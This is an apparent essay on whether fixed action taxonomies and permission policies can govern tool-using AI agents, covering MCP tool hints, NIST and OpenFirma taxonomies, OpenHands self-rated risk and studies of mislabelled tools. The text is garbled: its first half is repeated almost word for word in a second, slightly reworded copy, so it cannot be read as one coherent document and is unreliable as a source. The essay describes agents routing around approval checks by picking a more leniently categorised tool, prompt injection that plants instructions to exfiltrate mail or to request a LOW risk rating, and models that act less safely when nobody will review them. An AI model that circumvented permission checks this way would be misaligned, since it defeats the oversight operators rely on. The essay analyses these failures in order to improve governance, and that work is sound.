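# Whether fixed action taxonomies can govern open-ended AI agent behavior

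## What is an action taxonomy, and how does it govern an AI agent?

An action taxonomy is a finite list of categories, such as read, write, delete, pay and send externally, for sorting what an AI agent does so that one rule can cover a whole category. A company that gives an agent access to its email and accounts cannot list in advance every act the agent might choose, but it can write "payments need a person's approval" and rely on software to recognise the payments. The difficulty is that people must fix the list before they know everything the agent will do.

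### Agents, tools and the checkpoint

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes agentic AI systems as ones that keep acting towards a goal over an extended period "without their behavior having been specified in advance". *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes current agents that run for hours unattended, fix code, manage email and calendars, and buy things.

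A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through tools, which are functions a developer has exposed to it, such as sending an email or running a database query. A tool call names the tool and supplies its arguments. The sample call in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) names a weather lookup tool and supplies one argument, the location New York. The reply, a line of text about temperature and cloud, goes back to the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for these calls and replies. A server offers tools, a client (the application in which the agent runs) fetches the list, and the model chooses from it on its own. The list can change from hour to hour. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, so the protocol's vocabulary for describing tools reaches many agents. In what follows, an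 *action* is one step by which an agent affects or queries the world outside the model, usually a tool call with its arguments.

An operator can place a checkpoint between the call and its execution. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a common form, the policy decision point, which is a service that compares each call with the organisation's written rules and returns allow, deny or require approval. The service checks actions because controlling access to data is not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may be allowed to read the accounts but not to move the funds.

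### A labelling function and a policy

Call the set of possible actions *A* and the list of categories *K*. A labelling function *c* sends each action to a category, and a policy *p* sends each category to a decision:

*c* : *A* → *K*

*p* : *K* → {allow, ask, refuse}

An action *a* then receives the decision *p*(*c*(*a*)). If the decision is "ask", the action waits until a person approves it. The assigner, which decides the label, can be the agent, the tool's maker, the operator, a separate classifier or an authority.

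Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built the scheme in nearly this form. A language model reads the name, description and input schema of each MCP tool and attaches labels for its consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. The user sets allow, ask or never for each consequence, and a program between the agent and the tools applies those rules to every call. A tool may carry several labels, in which case the strictest matching rule wins. (That still fits the scheme, if one counts each combination of labels as a category.)

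A permission system can decide whether to allow an action without first putting it in a category. The decision function in *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for tool-using agents, takes the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy in force, and returns allow, prompt or deny. Such a function could give a different answer for every recipient of every email. With a taxonomy, the policy can take into account only the label that *c* assigns to an action, so two actions with the same label always get the same treatment. This restriction means that an operator with five categories has only five decisions to make, but it also causes most of the approach's problems.

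### How the scheme can fail

Suppose a finance team tells its agent to share the quarterly report with the auditors, who work for an outside firm. The agent can email the report, upload it to a company storage folder, or push it to a code repository, and the auditors have access to both the folder and the repository. The team uses the five categories above, and its policy is to allow reading and writing, ask before deleting or sending outside, and refuse payments. An honest assigner labels the email "send outside", so it waits for approval. The upload and the push change files in the company's own systems, so both count as "write" and go through immediately. The auditors can read the report after any of the three actions, but only the email needs a person's approval.

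Let *r*(*a*) be the decision the team would reach about an action *a* if it could examine the action itself, with all the facts and unlimited time. The scheme fails wherever *p*(*c*(*a*)) differs from *r*(*a*).

One cause is *mislabelling*, in which *c* returns a category to which the action does not belong. If the maker of the upload tool mistakenly or dishonestly declares it a reading tool, the team's rule for reading governs a tool that writes. Yan notes that a dangerous tool labelled harmless may escape the rule meant for it, while a harmless tool labelled dangerous usually causes only an unnecessary prompt or block.

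Sometimes an action fits no category, so *c* has none to return. This is a *gap*. For example, the agent might leave the report where it is and give the auditors a guest account on the folder, but none of the five categories covers granting access. The system therefore needs a default for actions without a label. In Yan's user study, which used four categories, 5 of the 18 actions in a simulated day fell outside all four, and the default allowed them.

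A *mixed category*, one whose actions deserve different decisions, causes trouble even when every label is correct. An email to the auditors and the same email to a newspaper are both "send outside", so any single rule for that category is wrong for one of them. The usual compromise is "ask", which requires a person to decide each time. The other remedy is to split the category by making *c* depend on the action's arguments. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the severity of agent actions in an office setting, gives the email tool one of two levels depending on whether the recipient is external, and grades cancelling a meeting by looking up who was due to attend. But splitting works only when the assigner can check the difference. A labeller that does not open attachments cannot tell a final report from a draft with unreleased figures if both have the same file name.

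For a single action, this list covers every cause of a wrong decision except a wrong rule, which is not the taxonomy's fault. The action's label is missing, wrong or right. If the label is right but the decision is still wrong, either the actions in that category deserve different treatment, or they all deserve the same treatment and the team wrote the wrong rule. The team can rewrite a wrong rule, but no rewriting of *p* will repair a mixed category.

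In *arbitrage*, an agent chooses between two truthfully labeled actions with much the same effect, and picks the one whose category has the lighter rule. With the auditors' report, the agent pushes to the repository instead of sending the email. If the right decision depends only on an action's effect, then *r* is the same for both actions while *p*∘*c* differs, so the scheme must be treating at least one of them wrongly. Arbitrage therefore requires a mixed category or a wrong rule, and the agent selects for these flaws. If the agent chose actions without regard to the rules, a category that was too lenient for a hundredth of its members might allow harm about a hundredth of the time. An agent that searches for a permitted route will find that hundredth and use it repeatedly.

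None of this requires bad intent. If an agent's email is waiting for approval and a second tool can do the same job, the agent may just try that tool. Shavit and colleagues described a related tactic that is even harder to catch, in which the agent sends a permitted email that persuades a person to carry out a forbidden act. Lawyers call the human version regulatory arbitrage.

### Three published taxonomies

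MCP's own vocabulary consists of four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to each tool. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol defines them as follows.

| Hint | If true | If false | Assumed when missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | It may modify it | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive updates | It makes only additive updates | True |
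| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | A repeat may have a further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with an open world of external entities, as web search does | Its domain is closed, as with a memory tool | True |

The destructive and idempotent hints have meaning only for tools that are not read-only, so the four hints give ten distinct categories (two for read-only tools and eight for the rest), not sixteen. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines a read-only tool as one that creates, updates and deletes nothing in any system.

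The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. A client that follows them treats a tool without hints as one that modifies things, perhaps destructively, is unsafe to repeat, and interacts with external entities. In a March 2026 post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol conceded that many servers ship without hints and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. The protocol does not supply *p*, but the maintainers suggest that a client could skip confirmation for a read-only tool, warn before a destructive one, retry an idempotent call after a failure, and scrutinise the output of an open-world tool. They also stress that a server can be labelled read-only and still delete files, which is why the specification includes a rule against trusting hints from untrusted servers. How often the hints are accurate has to be measured.

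A hint applies to a tool rather than to each call, so an email to the auditors and an email to a newspaper must share a label. A tool's risk also depends on the other tools in the session. The same post observes that a tool for searching mail is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. If the agent also has tools that read strangers' web pages and send messages out, an instruction planted on one of those pages could turn the search into the first step of a theft.

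NIST's tool taxonomies are meant to help developers tell each other what a system can do and to let outsiders report faults in common terms. NIST attaches no rules to the types they define. In January 2025, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation gathered about 140 experts, who did not settle on a single basis for sorting tools. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which NIST published that August, lists seven possible bases, including function, access, risk, reliability and autonomy. It sets out two taxonomies. The first sorts tools by what they enable, into eleven types under three purposes: perception (sensors, from databases to internet search), reasoning (planning, analysis and managing memory) and action (authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions, physical extensions, and interaction with humans or with other agents). The second is a grid that combines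 the level of access (read-only, constrained write or full write) with the environment (trusted or untrusted). For example, a research agent that only reads the open web has read-only access in an untrusted environment, while a coding agent in a trusted repository has full write access in a trusted one.

Of the three, OpenFirma, a governance layer that checks an agent's outgoing web requests, has the most complete version of *c* and *p*. OpenFirma's *Action classes* lists 44 categories with dotted names, such as payment.transfer, filesystem.delete and credential.read. Fifteen form a general base, and the rest cover GitHub (a code-hosting service), Stripe (a payment processor) and Gmail. OpenFirma's labelling function is a lookup table in which each row maps a request's method, host and path to a class. For example, a POST request to Stripe's address for payment intents becomes payment.transfer.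 The operator writes policy rules for these classes and can narrow a rule by host and path. By default, the system denies a request that matches no row.

Applied to the auditors' report, the three taxonomies give roughly these labels.

| Route | MCP hints | NIST type | OpenFirma class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Not read-only, additive, not idempotent, open world | Software extension | communication.external.send |
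| Upload to shared folder | Not read-only, destructive if the tool can overwrite files, open or closed world depending on what counts as external | Software extension, or computer use if the agent works through a web page | None until the operator maps the storage host, hence refused |
| Push to repository | Not read-only, additive unless the tool can overwrite history | Running code | A GitHub class, if a row covers the request |

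The team's five-category policy let the upload through, and OpenFirma's default stops it. Neither outcome depends much on whether the auditors should have the report. OpenFirma also leaves the request body out of both class and resource, and an email's recipient and attachment are in the body. A rule based only on class and resource therefore treats an email to the auditors the same as one to the newspaper.

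Other lists grade actions by how hard they are to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five levels of reversibility, with rules that depend on the arguments. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses twelve classes, from reading to creating further agents. It classes external communication as hard to reverse, but opening a pull request (a proposal to change the files in a repository) as a reversible internal write. This is a weakness in the quarterly report example, because once the auditors have read the report, opening the pull request is as irreversible as external communication.

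### The case for a fixed list

OpenFirma's documentation argues that without a fixed vocabulary, a rule against leaking data would have to name every paste site, issue tracker and mail relay through which data can leave, and new ones keep appearing. With a category for external sending, a single rule covers them all and still applies after a change of email provider. *AIRGuard* (2026) takes the same approach to differences between agent frameworks, giving equivalent operations one label from a "fixed action vocabulary" so that one policy can check them all. It keeps the target, the expected effect and the source of the instruction alongside the label, which reduces the detail lost by grouping operations together.

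The portability is real, but it moves some of the work to the mapping table, where someone must still enter the hosts. OpenFirma lists this among its drawbacks. Its sample table also puts a weather lookup in the same class as a post to a public paste site. An operator who wants to allow the first and block the second has to write a rule that names the paste site, and is back to listing destinations. Still, refusing by default is better than using a blocklist, because a forgotten host causes inconvenience rather than a possible leak.

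Predictability seems to me a stronger argument, and one that critics of rigid categories tend to underrate.

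## What is an action taxonomy, and how does it govern an AI agent?

An action taxonomy is a finite list of categories for an AI agent's actions, such as read, write, delete, pay and send externally, that lets one rule cover a whole category. A company that gives an agent access to its email and accounts cannot list every action the agent might choose, but it can write a rule such as "payments need a person's approval" and rely on software to recognise the payments. The difficulty is that people must write the list before they know everything the agent might do.

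### Agents, tools and the checkpoint

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, described agentic systems as ones that keep acting towards a goal over an extended period "without their behavior having been specified in advance". *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes current agents that run for hours unattended, fix code, manage mailboxes and calendars, and buy things.

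A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through tools, functions that a developer has exposed to it, such as one that sends an email or one that runs a database query. A tool call names the tool and supplies its arguments. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for offering and calling tools. A server offers tools, a client (the application in which the agent runs) fetches the list, which may change over time, and the model selects from it. In the sample call in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tool looks up the weather, its one argument is the location New York, and the model receives a short text about temperature and cloud. Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month, so the protocol's vocabulary for describing tools reaches many agents. In what follows, an *action* is one step by which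 an agent affects or queries the world outside the model, usually a tool call with its arguments.

An operator can place a checkpoint between the call and its execution. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a common form, the policy decision point, which is a service that compares each call with the organisation's written rules and returns allow, deny or require approval. The service checks the action because controlling access to data is not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may be authorised to read the accounts but not to move the funds.

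### A labelling function and a policy

Call the set of possible actions *A* and the list of categories *K*. A labelling function *c* sends each action to a category, and a policy *p* sends each category to a decision:

*c* : *A* → *K*

*p* : *K* → {allow, ask, refuse}

An action *a* then receives the decision *p*(*c*(*a*)). If the decision is "ask", the action waits until a person approves it. The label's assigner can be the agent, the tool's maker, the operator, a separate classifier or an authority.

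Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built the scheme in nearly this form. A language model reads the name, description and input schema of each MCP tool and attaches labels for its consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting. The user sets allow, ask or never for each consequence, and a program between the agent and the tools applies those rules to every call. A tool may carry several labels, in which case the strictest matching rule wins. (That still fits the scheme, if one counts each combination of labels as a category.)

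A permission system can work without categories. The decision function in *Agentao* (2026), a runtime for tool-using agents, takes the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy in force, and returns allow, prompt or deny. Such a function could return a different decision for every recipient of every email. A taxonomy requires everything the policy considers about an action to pass through *c*, so two actions with the same label always get the same treatment. This restriction reduces the operator's work, since five categories need only five decisions, but it also causes most of the approach's problems.

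### How the scheme can fail

Suppose a finance team tells its agent to share the quarterly report with the auditors, who work for an outside firm. The agent can email the report, upload it to a company storage folder that the auditors can open, or push it to a code repository they can also access. The team uses the five categories above. Its policy allows reading and writing, requires approval before deleting or sending outside, and forbids payments. An honest assigner labels the email "send outside", so it waits for approval. The upload and the push change files in the company's own systems, so both count as "write" and go through immediately. All three actions let the auditors read the report, but only the email needs a person's approval.

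Let *r*(*a*) be the decision the team would reach about an action if it judged the action itself, with all the facts and unlimited time. The scheme fails wherever *p*(*c*(*a*)) differs from *r*(*a*).

One cause is *mislabelling*, where *c* returns a category the action does not belong to. If the maker of the upload tool has declared it a reading tool, by mistake or deliberately, the team's rule for reading governs a tool that writes. Yan notes that a dangerous tool labelled harmless may bypass the rule meant for it, while the opposite error usually causes only an unnecessary prompt or block.

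When *c* has no category to return for an action, the taxonomy has a *gap*. For example, the agent might leave the report where it is and give the auditors a guest account on the folder. No file moves, and none of the five categories covers granting access. The system therefore needs a default treatment for actions without a label. In Yan's user study, which used four categories, 5 of the 18 actions in a simulated day fell outside all four, and the system let them run by default.

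A *mixed category* causes trouble even when every label is correct. An email to the auditors and the same email to a newspaper are both "send outside", but they deserve different decisions, so any single rule for the category is wrong for one of them. The usual compromise is "ask", which requires a person to make the distinction each time. The other remedy is to split the category by letting *c* take the arguments into account. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the severity of agent actions in an office setting, gives the email tool one of two levels depending on whether the recipient is external, and grades a meeting cancellation by looking up the participants. But splitting works only when the labeller can check the relevant difference. A labeller that does not open attachments cannot distinguish a final report from a draft containing unreleased figures if both have the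 same file name.

A wrong decision about a single action has only four possible causes: the label is missing, the label is wrong, the category mixes actions that deserve different treatment, or the team wrote the wrong rule for the category. The last is not a fault of the taxonomy, and the team can fix it by rewriting the rule, but no change to *p* can fix a mixed category.

In *arbitrage*, an agent chooses between two truthfully labeled actions with much the same effect and picks the one whose category has the lighter rule. For example, the agent pushes the auditors' report to the repository instead of emailing it. If the right decision depends only on an action's effect, then *r* is the same for both actions while *p*(*c*) differs, so the scheme must treat at least one of them wrongly. Arbitrage therefore requires a mixed category or a wrong rule. If the agent chose actions without regard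 to the rules, actions in a category that was too lenient for a hundredth of its members might do harm about a hundredth of the time. An agent that searches for a permitted route can find those actions and use them repeatedly.

None of this requires bad intent. An agent whose email is waiting for approval may simply try a second tool that does the same job. Shavit and colleagues described a related tactic that is even harder to catch, in which the agent sends a permitted email that persuades a person to carry out the forbidden act. Lawyers call the human version regulatory arbitrage.

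### Three published taxonomies

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own vocabulary of four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to each tool. Its July 2026 revision defines them as follows.

| Hint | If true | If false | Assumed when missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | It may modify it | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may make destructive updates | It makes only additive updates | True |
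| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | A repeat may have a further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool may interact with an open world of external entities, as web search does | Its domain is closed, as with a memory tool | True |

The destructive and idempotent hints apply only when the tool is not read-only, so the four hints give ten distinct categories (two for read-only tools and eight for the rest), not sixteen. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, defines a read-only tool as one that does not create, update or delete anything in any system.

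The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. A client that follows them treats a tool without hints as if it modifies things, perhaps destructively, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches outside parties. A March 2026 post from the Model Context Protocol's maintainers conceded that many servers ship without hints and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. The protocol supplies no *p*, but the post suggests what a client might do: skip the confirmation for a read-only tool, warn before a destructive one, retry an idempotent call after a failure, and scrutinise what an open-world tool brings back. It also stresses that a server can claim to be read-only and delete files anyway, which is why the specification tells clients to distrust hints unless they trust the server. How often the hints are accurate has to be measured.

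A hint applies to a tool, not to each call, so an email to the auditors and an email to a newspaper must share a label. The risk also depends on which other tools are available in the session. According to the same post, a tool for searching mail is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. If the agent also has tools that read strangers' web pages and send messages out, an instruction planted on one of those pages could lead it to search the mail and send what it finds to an attacker.

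NIST's taxonomies of agent tools are meant to help developers tell each other what a system can do and to let outsiders report faults in common terms. In January 2025 NIST held a workshop with about 140 experts. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which NIST published that August, lists seven possible bases for sorting tools, including function, access, risk, reliability and autonomy, but the participants did not settle on one. The report sets out two taxonomies. One sorts tools by what they enable, with eleven types grouped under perception (sensors, from databases to internet search), reasoning (planning, analysis, managing memory) and action (authentication, computer use, running code, software extensions, physical extensions, and interaction with humans or with other agents). The other is a grid that sorts by level of access (read-only, constrained write or full write) and by whether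 the environment is trusted. For example, a research agent that only reads the open web has read-only access in an untrusted environment, while a coding agent in a trusted repository has full write access in a trusted one. NIST attaches no rules to any of these types.

OpenFirma, a governance layer that checks an agent's outgoing web requests, has the most complete *c* and *p* of the three. Its *Action classes* describes 44 categories with dotted names, such as payment.transfer, filesystem.delete and credential.read. Fifteen form a general base, and the rest cover GitHub (a code-hosting service), Stripe (a payment processor) and Gmail. OpenFirma's labelling function is a lookup table in which each row maps a request's method, host and path to a class. For example, a POST request to Stripe's address for payment intents becomes payment.transfer. The operator writes policy rules for classes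 and can narrow a rule by host and path. By default, the system denies a request that matches no row.

Applied to the auditors' report, the three taxonomies give roughly these labels.

| Route | MCP hints | NIST type | OpenFirma class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Not read-only, additive, not idempotent, open world | Software extension | communication.external.send |
| Upload to shared folder | Not read-only, destructive if the tool can overwrite files, open or closed world depending on what counts as external | Software extension, or computer use if the agent works through a web page | None until the operator maps the storage host, hence refused |
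| Push to repository | Not read-only, additive unless the tool can overwrite history | Running code | A GitHub class, if a row covers the request |

The team's five-category policy allowed the upload, and OpenFirma's default blocks it, but neither result depends much on whether the auditors should have the report. OpenFirma also excludes the request body from both the class and the host-and-path details. When an agent sends mail through a web service, the body normally contains the recipient and the attachment, so a rule based only on the class, host and path cannot distinguish a message to the auditors from one to the newspaper.

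Other lists grade actions by how hard they are to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five levels of reversibility, with rules that depend on an action's arguments. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has twelve classes, from reading to creating further agents. It classes external communication as hard to reverse, but opening a pull request (a proposal to change the files in a repository) as a reversible internal write. This is a weakness, because once the auditors have read the quarterly report, sharing it through a pull request is as irreversible as sending it to them.

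### The case for a fixed list

According to OpenFirma's documentation, without a fixed vocabulary of actions, a rule against leaking data would have to name every paste site, issue tracker and mail relay through which data can leave, and new ones keep appearing. With a category for external sending, a single rule covers them all and still applies after a change of email provider. *AIRGuard* (2026) similarly gives equivalent operations in different agent frameworks one label from a "fixed action vocabulary" so that one policy can check them all. It keeps the target, the expected effect and the source of the instruction alongside the label, which preserves some of the detail the label omits.

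This approach is portable, but somebody must still enter the hosts in the mapping table, which OpenFirma lists as a drawback. Its sample table also puts a weather lookup in the same class as a post to a public paste site. An operator who wants to allow the lookup but block the post has to write a rule that names the paste site, which means listing destinations again. Still, when the default is refusal, forgetting to list a host may block a useful request but won't leak data, which makes this safer than a blocklist.

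Predictability is probably the stronger argument. A lookup table returns the same class for the same request every time, and text on a web page cannot change that result. Yan warns that a language model in the same role may label one tool description differently on separate runs, and that a hostile server could plant instructions for it. A wrong row in the table will mislabel every matching request, but an operator who finds the error can correct it once and know that it will stay correct. An auditor can also count log entries marked payment.transfer across providers without learning what each provider's web addresses mean.

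It is less clear whether standing rules also save human attention. In Yan's experiment with 113 people, setting rules by category instead of approving every action cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per simulated day, but it also blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the agent's unrequested actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, the rules had sent 133 to a person as intended, and the person had approved them.

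A shared list also makes agents comparable. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, each agent's profile specifies permitted and prohibited classes of action, so a bank can compare two products. This works only if both vendors use the same terms in the same way, which they don't currently have to do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) defines a destructive tool as one whose effect nobody can undo, which includes a tool that sends email. MCP's definition contrasts destructive updates with additive ones. An email adds a message and removes nothing, so the maker of a mail tool could truthfully mark it non-destructive. Two agents could therefore both come with the promise "asks before destructive actions", but only one would ask before sending an email.

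## How accurate are the labels that agents and tool makers apply themselves?

Even when people agree on what "destructive" means, someone must still apply the label to each tool and each call. Often this is the tool's maker, who describes the tool once, when publishing it, or the agent, which rates each action as it takes it. Makers and agents make different mistakes because they have different information. The maker of a mail tool knows the code but cannot know whether the next message will go to the auditors or to a newspaper. The agent has the recipient and the reason for writing, but it normally cannot see the code and has to rely on the maker's description. Its rating can therefore repeat the maker's mistakes and add new ones.

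### Tools without hints

Many tools have no hints. For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) took a full snapshot of the official MCP registry in July 2026 and requested tool lists from all 9,234 servers with a remote address. At least one tool was returned by 4,838 servers, for 98,291 tools in total. They did not call any of the tools, so their census covers what makers declare, not what the tools do.

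At least one of the four hints appears on 74.0% of the tools, and all four appear on 61.7%. These totals depend heavily on a single publisher, which supplied 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) and set all four hints on every one. About four in five of that publisher's tools appear to share one combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world), judging by how far the combination's share falls when the publisher is excluded. Labels applied from a template can still be accurate, since a firm with thousands of lookup tools could truthfully mark them all read-only. But the presence of a hint is weak evidence that anyone thought about the particular tool.

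For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 packages at random from 7,258 for servers that run on the user's own machine, and tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying passwords. The 195 that started properly listed 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% carry no hints. The same method found no hints on 41.5% of tools in a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, so a study of well-known servers would overstate how many tools are labelled.

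| | Trofimov and Novikov, all remote tools | The same, without the largest publisher | Afsar, random draw of local servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% | 58.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% | Not reported |
| Read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world | 39.9% | 7.3% | Not reported |
| Declares a destructive operation | 3.1% | 3.2% | Not reported |

In Afsar's sample, 72 servers label every tool, 122 label none, and no server labels only some. A missing hint therefore gives no information about the particular tool. On an unlabelled server, a client can't use labels to distinguish the tool that lists files from the tool that deletes them. A client that applies MCP's pessimistic defaults has to interrupt the user for both, which gives its developers a reason to relax the defaults.

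The low share of tools that declare a destructive operation is hard to interpret, partly because the hint has no meaning for the many tools that only read data. Just 12.9% of the tools in the census have a destructive hint that applies, and roughly three-quarters of those are labeled as making only additive changes. Some of these could be mail tools, whose makers can truthfully choose that label. The census cannot show how many of the other additive labels are false, because checking them requires looking at the code.

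### Descriptions checked against code

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, did look at the code, though they compared it with the tools' written descriptions and not with the hints. For each tool they distinguish the functions that the description conveys (Φ_claim) from those the code performs (Φ_act), and the side effects that the description discloses (Ψ_claim) from those the code produces (Ψ_act). A tool is inconsistent if

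Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

A tool's functions have to match its description, so failing to perform a described function counts as an inconsistency. Its side effects only have to stay within what the description discloses, so a tool that never makes a file write listed in its description is acceptable in this respect.

The researchers extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. For each tool, their detector collects the main function, the project's own functions that it calls (to a depth of three), and any sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model then uses this material to answer two questions, whether the tool's description is consistent with the code and whether it is inconsistent. If the answers conflict, a third prompt resolves the disagreement. Asking both questions mattered because each one alone led to errors. On real tools that people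 had checked by hand, the model found only 47% of the mismatches when asked only about consistency. When asked only about inconsistency, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were false.

The detector flagged 1,907 of the 19,200 tools as inconsistent. The paper's headline figure is therefore 9.93%, but 2,170 of the 19,200 have no description to compare. Among the 17,030 that do, the rate is 11.20%. The detector found at least one inconsistent tool on 775 servers, or 35%. An agent connected to three servers picked at random would have about a 73% chance of having access to at least one such tool, although people do not pick servers at random and the popular ones may be better.

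To validate the detector, two of the researchers independently checked 400 of its verdicts, half of them "consistent" and half "inconsistent", and a third settled their disagreements. They found 8 false alarms and 5 misses, which Shi and colleagues report as 96.00% precision and 97.46% recall (the share of real mismatches that the detector finds). This overstates recall for the full collection, which has about eight times as many passed tools as flagged ones, while the sample has equal numbers of each. If 5 in every 200 passed tools are inconsistent, the detector missed about 380 among the 15,123 it passed. Correcting for both kinds of error gives roughly 2,200 inconsistent tools, or 13% of those with a description. Five misses are too few to make that estimate precise, but the true rate is probably somewhat higher than the published one.

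Shi and colleagues sort the mismatches into seven types. The examples below are real tools, and some belong to more than one type. The last column applies the finance team's five categories (read, write, delete, pay and send outside).

| Type | Description | What the code does | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclaimed function | Local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates | None, since both are reading |
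| Overclaimed function | Asks for the user's approval before submitting an order to an exchange | Submits the order at once | None, but the promised check is absent |
| Undeclared function | Saves generated code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions | "Write" hides a change of access |
| Ambiguous function | "Process some data" | Puts two values into a fixed sentence | The labeller has to guess |
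| Undeclared resource use | Sends a document to a named service and returns the text | Also leaves intermediate files on the disk | "Send outside" omits a write |
| Undeclared change of state | Runs database queries "safely" | Runs any database command and commits the result | A tool that sounds like reading can write or delete |
| Undeclared data leak | Converts a PDF on the user's machine | Uploads the PDF to an outside service | "Read" should be "send outside" |

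Mismatched functions make up 75.2% of the cases, including the 35.4% that are overclaims. Many of these would waste an agent's time without causing a permission rule to fail. Undeclared side effects, which are more likely to put a tool in the wrong category, make up the other 24.8%, or about 2.8% of all tools with a description. This split is only a rough guide, because the order tool counts as an overclaimed function, yet an operator who trusted its description might leave out a confirmation step that the code also lacks.

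None of the three studies measures how often a hint is false. The description study is still relevant to permission labels, because some systems derive their labels from descriptions. Yan's labeller, for example, does not examine the code, so it could not detect that the PDF converter sends files outside.

### How an agent rates its own action

Letting the agent assign the label seems to solve part of this problem, since the agent has the arguments of the call. OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, has this built in. When a developer turns on the analyser that uses the agent's own model, OpenHands adds a required security_risk field to the inputs of every tool that is not read-only, and the model fills it in along with the other arguments.

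Suppose an agent running in OpenHands decides to delete a folder of old drafts. The model writes a single tool call containing the command, the folder's location and a risk rating, say LOW. OpenHands extracts the rating, stores it with its record of the action, and passes it to a confirmation policy, which compares it with a threshold. The threshold is HIGH unless the developer changes it. If the rating is at or above the threshold, the agent pauses until the user approves. Otherwise the action runs, so here the folder is deleted before the user hears about it. No second model checks the call, and the rating takes almost no extra computation.

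The levels are LOW, MEDIUM, HIGH and UNKNOWN, where UNKNOWN means the action's risk has not been assessed. By default, the policy requires the user to confirm UNKNOWN actions, though a developer can turn this off. Unrated actions are therefore treated more strictly than MEDIUM ones, which run without confirmation under the default threshold. This is a sensible precaution for when a model fails to give a rating, but it doesn't help when a model rates a HIGH-risk action as LOW.

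The weakness is that the same model applies the labelling function *c* and chooses the action in the same step. If the model has concluded that nobody needs the drafts, it will probably also conclude that deleting them is low-risk. An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page telling the agent to send out a file can ask for a LOW rating in the same sentence. The field also depends on whether the tool is read-only. If OpenHands takes that status from a false hint by the tool's maker, the model can't rate the tool.

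OpenHands lets developers plug in other analysers, so they don't have to rely on the model's own rating alone. The usefulness of that rating depends on whether models notice a risk when they act.

### Recognising a risk and acting on it

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three abilities separately, using 328 simulated episodes in which an agent had done something risky, such as deleting files from a nearly full disk without checking whether they mattered. In the knowledge test, a model read a short abstract account of the episode and said whether the action was risky. In the identification test, it judged the full record. In the execution test, it took over just before the risky step and chose the next action itself.

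Every model passed more than 98% of the knowledge tests. Pass rates fell to between 60.3% and 88.4% for identification, and to between 4.8% and 25.6% for execution. The knowledge scores are less impressive than they look because every episode was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. A bias toward "yes" doesn't easily explain the drop from knowledge to identification, because "yes" was the right answer there too. However, these models date from 2023 to early 2025, so their scores, especially for execution, are weak evidence about current models.

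In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on 20 later models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. They cut off records of tool use at a critical moment and asked each model for its next thought and action. In some scenarios the agent could carry out the request safely, and in others it could not and should have asked, refused or proposed something else. The leading models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases where the request could be carried out safely and in 27–40% of cases where it could not. In the second group, the general open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, acted unsafely 58–83% of the time.

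Models whose written reasoning weighed the risk generally acted more safely, though one small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, still acted unsafely about half the time after spelling out the consequences. Across the models, unsafe acts most often occurred when the model did not recognise the risk and did as it was told. Human judges agreed only moderately on how much risk a model had recognised in its reasoning, and rather better on whether an action was safe, so the figures for unsafe acts are more reliable than those for recognition.

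Shang and colleagues also altered scenarios so that nobody could review an action before it took effect. Of 86 cases in which a model had been safe in the original scenario, 45 became unsafe. In one scenario, models that had withheld customers' personal data from an outside party released the same data once the user had authorised the sharing in advance and become unavailable. If a model's caution depends on whether it expects someone to check, it may also rate actions as less risky when a permission system no longer requires the user's approval.

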